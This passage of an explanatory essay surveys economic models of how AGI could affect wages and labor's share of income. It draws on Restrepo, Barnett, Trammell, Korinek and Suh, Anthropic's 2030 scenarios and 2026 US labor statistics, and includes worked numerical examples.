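Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also shows that average wages in this world are at least as high as before AGI. A representative group of workers sent to a zone without AI would produce what it did before AGI. If the group had been adding less than that to the AI economy, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so the move cannot increase it. The group must therefore have been earning at least its old wages.

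This result is about the average wage. People whose pay was high because their skill was scarce can lose a great deal when AI learns the last task that only they could do. If compute is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly, but if compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay.

The argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. It fails in the 100-worker example because machinery and buildings are scarce too, and a group sent away without them would produce nothing. When agents become available at a capital stock of 800, the wage is 1 instead of 1.41. A weaker result still holds, that income from everything other than compute cannot fall. Wages and profits together rise from 283 to 300, but wages fall from 141 to 100 while profits rise from 141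 to 200, so workers who own no capital are worse off.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts with the scarce inputs that Restrepo's result leaves out. At first, the scarce input might be ordinary capital. The world's stock of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would be a huge task. If AI workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they use, each additional worker, human or AI, adds less output, and wages fall.

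Later the scarce inputs would be land and energy, which investment cannot expand indefinitely. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited land kept most people near subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because starvation would reduce the number of workers and push wages back up. AI systems need only enough energy and hardware to keep running, which may cost much less than feeding a person. Their number could keep growing after wages had fallen too low for people to live on, and the demand for land to run them could raise the price of farmland.

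Technical progress can offset this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it could keep wages rising for many years after AGI. But he does not think such progress can continue forever, because productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

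A shortage of land doesn't seem enough to justify the 20-year estimate. Suppose land receives a tenth of all income, and every other input, including AI labor, grows a thousandfold with no technical progress. In the standard production function that Barnett uses, wages fall by half. That is a serious loss, but it requires an enormous expansion. Wages would fall faster if land took a growing share of income as it became scarcer, or if ordinary capital grew much more slowly than AI labor.

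Philip Trammell, an economist who has compared the assumptions behind such predictions, also thinks natural resources are a weak constraint for now, because they receive a small share of income. He criticizes the common argument that nobody will hire a person if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because people will pay a lot for a kilowatt-hour if it can do a day's work. Cheap AI reliably lowers wages across the economy only if something else runs short, or if a certain kind of capital becomes more productive.

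Without such a shortage, the effect depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot. Trammell's formula applies to the 100-worker example if investors can turn ordinary capital into robots. At the turning point, each worker has 4 units of capital. If a robot also takes 4 units to build, the wage settles at 1. If it takes 16, the wage settles at 2, because investors build no robots until the wage reaches that level. Halving the capital needed from 4 units to 2 lowers the wage to 0.71 rather than 0.5, because robots that take less capital to build raise the return on each unit of capital.

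Trammell also describes how wages could fall very low without a shortage of land. Some capital, such as a carpenter's tools, helps people work, and some works without people. If technology improves the second kind much faster, investors will move their money into it and leave people with less equipment. Wages can then fall toward zero even while the economy grows. This is perhaps a more immediate danger than running out of land, and it does not require AI to be a perfect substitute for people.

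Restrepo and Barnett therefore disagree more about the other inputs the economy needs than about AI. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, while Barnett expects physical limits to outweigh this eventually. Both accept that total income could rise enormously while wages do badly. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by the AI company Mechanize, predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people can also live on investments. People without investments would share in that rise only if someone shared the income with them.

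## How far growth and capital's share could rise

Restrepo's vanishing labor share applies to an economy in which AI can already do every kind of work. Before then, wages depend partly on how quickly capital grows. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation makes labor more plentiful by taking over work that people used to do, while investment makes labor scarce again because additional machines are of little use without people to do what machines can't.

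### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh break human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity and none above it, and that level rises as computers improve. Output requires all the tasks, so a shortage of any one limits how much the others can contribute.

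An invented example with 100 workers illustrates the race. Suppose a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines can do a fraction *a* of the tasks, output is 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. Once the wage falls to the return on a machine, people and machines share the automated tasks and output is K + L.

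| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 250 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 400 | 400 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 80% | 400 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 1,600 | 1,250 | 6.25 | 50% |
| 100% | 1,600 | 1,700 | 1 | 6% |

With 400 machines, automation at first raises wages because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Once machines can do 80 percent of tasks, labor is no longer scarce and a worker earns the same as a machine. Quadrupling the number of machines then raises the wage to 6.25, because the fifth of the work that machines can't do limits total output. But if machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

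The long-run outcome depends on whether people ever run out of tasks that are too complex for machines. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as they would if the brain can do only so much calculation, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is no maximum, wages can rise forever, as long as enough very complex tasks remain.

Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. In the first, "business as usual", output and wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century. The second assumes full automation within 20 years and the third within five. In both, growth is about ten times faster but wages collapse. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work, such as office jobs, and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse and then recover once capital catches up.

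That fourth case is closest to Lewis, whom Korinek and Suh don't mention in their review of earlier work. Automation creates surplus labor, investment uses it up, and wages then rise with output, as they do after a Lewis turning point. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might reserve for people. Enough of these jobs could keep labor scarce even after machines can do everything.

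### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* with Charles Jones and three others. Anthropic's own institute published the paper in September 2026. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities or calling them predictions.

In the model, either labor or capital does each task, whichever is cheaper, and AI counts as capital. About 62 percent of workers have cognitive jobs, in management, the professions, sales and offices, and AI affects only these jobs. The other group includes builders and electricians. People who lose cognitive jobs must search for new ones and find it hard to change occupation. Cognitive pay also adjusts slowly, closing half of the gap to its market level each year, so some of the harm to workers is unemployment.

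The scenarios differ mainly in how many tasks AI can do by 2030, how often firms use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers rather than assisting them, and how many new tasks people get. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of the economy's tasks and firms use it for 60 percent of those, so it does 30 percent of all work, or almost half of cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity on that work, nine-tenths of its use replaces workers, and people get no new tasks.

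| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
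| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Growth of 15 percent a year would double income per person about every five years if it lasted. Growth could be even faster, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the ways AI research could speed itself up.

The 11.5 percent fall in cognitive wages in the extreme scenario also depends on how slowly wages adjust. If wages were fully flexible, cognitive wages would fall by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

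### Why total labor income barely changes

Suppose output in 2030 would be 100 without AI, with workers receiving 60. In the extreme scenario, output is 132 and workers receive 45 percent of it, which is again about 60. Capital's income rises from 40 to about 72, so the owners of capital receive all the extra output. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, and other workers together gain nearly as much money as cognitive workers lose.

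Profits absorb the gains here, as they do in Lewis's economy, but only because the larger economy happens to offset labor's smaller share. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) ran the scenarios over ten years instead and found that workers as a whole would need compensation only in the modest scenario.

Compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would cost about 9 percent of GDP in 2030, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology. Tabarrok thinks they are too pessimistic about adjustment, since a retiring accountant doesn't have to retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing over accounting. That helps over ten years, but Tabarrok concedes that it does little by 2030.

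### How much capital can the economy add?

The results are sensitive to the supply of capital. AI's productivity gains go partly to wages and partly to the return on capital. In the substantial scenario, wages would rise by about 5.5 percent if the rental price of capital stayed the same. But AI would increase demand for capital and raise the rental price by 4.6 percent, so wages would rise by only about 2 percent.

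Anthropic assumes in its main results that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. If it grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise, average wages in the extreme scenario end up 9.2 percent lower than without AI, and the labor share falls to 41 percent. If capital is in unlimited supply at its usual return, average wages are 30.1 percent higher and the labor share is 49 percent.

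When one input to production is in unlimited supply, its price stays fixed and the gains go to whoever supplies the scarce input. Lewis assumed unlimited labor, so the owners of capital gained. If capital were unlimited instead, workers would gain, as long as the economy still needed them for some work. Plentiful compute therefore holds wages down when AI agents can do everything people do, but raises average wages in a model where AI does only 30 percent of the work.

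Lewis's capitalists also financed growth by reinvesting their profits. The Anthropic model leaves out saving decisions and assumes that investors will supply more capital when the return rises. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Since capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP.

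Profits alone could not pay for that. Capital's extra income reaches about a third of a year's GDP only in 2030. Even if owners had received that much every year from mid-2026 and saved all of it, they would have covered less than 60 percent of the cost. The rest would have to come from other savers or from abroad. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify this by noting that investors worldwide finance compute and that it takes a year or two to build. If their assumption is too optimistic, wages will do worse than their main results suggest.

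### A smaller share can mean higher wages

The average wage is labor's share multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts the share by 1 percent but raises output per worker by 3 percent, wages rise by about 2 percent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation raises wages in this way in rich countries. They prove that in a competitive economy, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. In the example with 400 machines, that share is about 72 percent, so automation raises wages until labor's share falls to that level and lowers them if the share falls further.

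Autor and Kausik estimate that the labor share is above its wage-maximizing level in all twelve countries they studied. In the United States, they find that a 1 percent fall in the share goes with a 2.4 percent rise in wages, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

Autor and Kausik's proof is more convincing than their estimates. Their formula for the effect on wages includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, whose value depends on whether capital is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars, so the estimates may partly reflect the choice of units. Autor and Kausik also warn that the result does not apply if the labor share falls because companies have gained market power, in which case wages fall. Still, a falling labor share is not enough to show that wages are stagnating.

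### If physical work holds AI back

In the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) give a different reason to doubt extreme predictions. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which requires a person or machine to be present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. AI can improve a school's teaching materials, but someone still has to manage the class.

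If physical work and intelligence work complement each other, adding more intelligence eventually raises output very little. Suppose output is P × I / (P + I), where P is physical work and I is intelligence work. With 100 units of each, output is 50. Ten times as much intelligence raises it to 91, and another tenfold increase raises it only to 99.

AI pushes people out of intelligence work and into physical work. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, which holds AI capital fixed, wages rise as automation begins and fall as it nears completion. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and level off sometime after AI takes over all intelligence work. Wages end up flat, as in Lewis's model, but at a higher level and because physical work is scarce rather than because labor is plentiful.

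In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people employed in intelligence work falls. A fall in that share does not necessarily mean lower wages, because higher output can offset it.

The main weakness of this argument is that it assumes robots will remain much harder to improve than software. If robots could do physical work as cheaply as AI does mental work, physical work would no longer protect wages.

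### Will people still pay for people?

Even if robots could do every job perfectly, humans might keep some work because customers prefer a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects spending to shift toward a "relational sector", where part of a service's value comes from the person providing it. This sector includes nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and art. Imas compares the shift to the decline of farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. As food became cheaper, people spent more of their money on other things.

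Imas cites research attributing over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, participants valued a human-made art print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print just 21 percent more. Imas accepts that the labor share may fall, but thinks it will remain substantial.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how a mild preference for human work could produce an even stronger result. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L, fixed at 1, is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people. Yet labor's share of spending rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. This happens because people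 tire of machine-made goods as they consume more of them, while human services stay scarce.

Trammell nonetheless thinks the labor share will probably approach zero, because the example assumes a fixed range of machine-made goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive almost none of total spending. Advanced AI could invent new goods much faster. Human services also take time to consume, and Trammell expects machine-made entertainment to become good enough that many people won't want to spend their time on anything else.

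In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to the future, because they choose from the goods that exist now and future consumers will have new ones. This is a good objection to predicting the labor share from billionaires' tastes. Singers may be a poor guide too. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that a better example is a doctor who leaves the paperwork to machines but still delivers the diagnosis because patients want a human to do it. Nobody has good data on how much people would pay to keep a human in such jobs, and Trammell said the outcome "could go either way".

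Neither view implies flat wages. If demand for human services grows, displaced workers will have better-paid work to go to instead of forming a pool of surplus labor. Trammell's prediction is about labor's share of income. He thinks wages could still rise, though he does not rule out that they fall to zero.

### The labor market in 2026

Workers' share of income in US business outside farming fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest in the official series, which begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's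 *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Neither measure is comparable with the 60 percent from which Anthropic's scenarios start, so 49.6 percent does not mean that the economy is most of the way to the extreme scenario.

Taxes may explain some of the recent decline in labor's share. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken notes that the official business series counts customs duties and other taxes on production as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. Customs duties have surged recently. When Prakken removes these taxes, he finds no fall in labor's share between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, though his data end before the latest record lows. The share fell by about 8 percentage points between 2000 and 2022, before AI agents were in wide use.

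By mid-2026, AI was probably still doing too little work to have shifted much income from labor to capital. Anthropic's scenarios start from an estimate that AI did about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks at that time. In the scenarios' model, even if every use of AI had replaced a worker, the labor share would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The 1.4 percent estimate is deliberately conservative and relies partly on data from late 2025, so the true figure may be higher.

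Pay is still rising, though more slowly than output. In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while labor costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). These figures imply that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of about 2.9 percent before inflation. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and productivity rose 2.1 percent over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

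Unemployment figures show little sign of displaced workers. An analysis by Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the scenarios, found that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers (Fortune, 2026). The national unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June.

This is evidence against mass displacement so far, but it would miss much of what a Lewis-type process might involve, such as people leaving office jobs for worse-paid ones without becoming unemployed. To detect surplus labor, researchers would need to track pay, as output grows, both in jobs that AI can do and in the jobs people move into. Neither a falling national labor share nor rising average pay is enough to tell whether AI is holding wages down.

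Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, as Axios reported in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), although other economic shocks could hide the early signs. In Anthropic's model, the three scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027.
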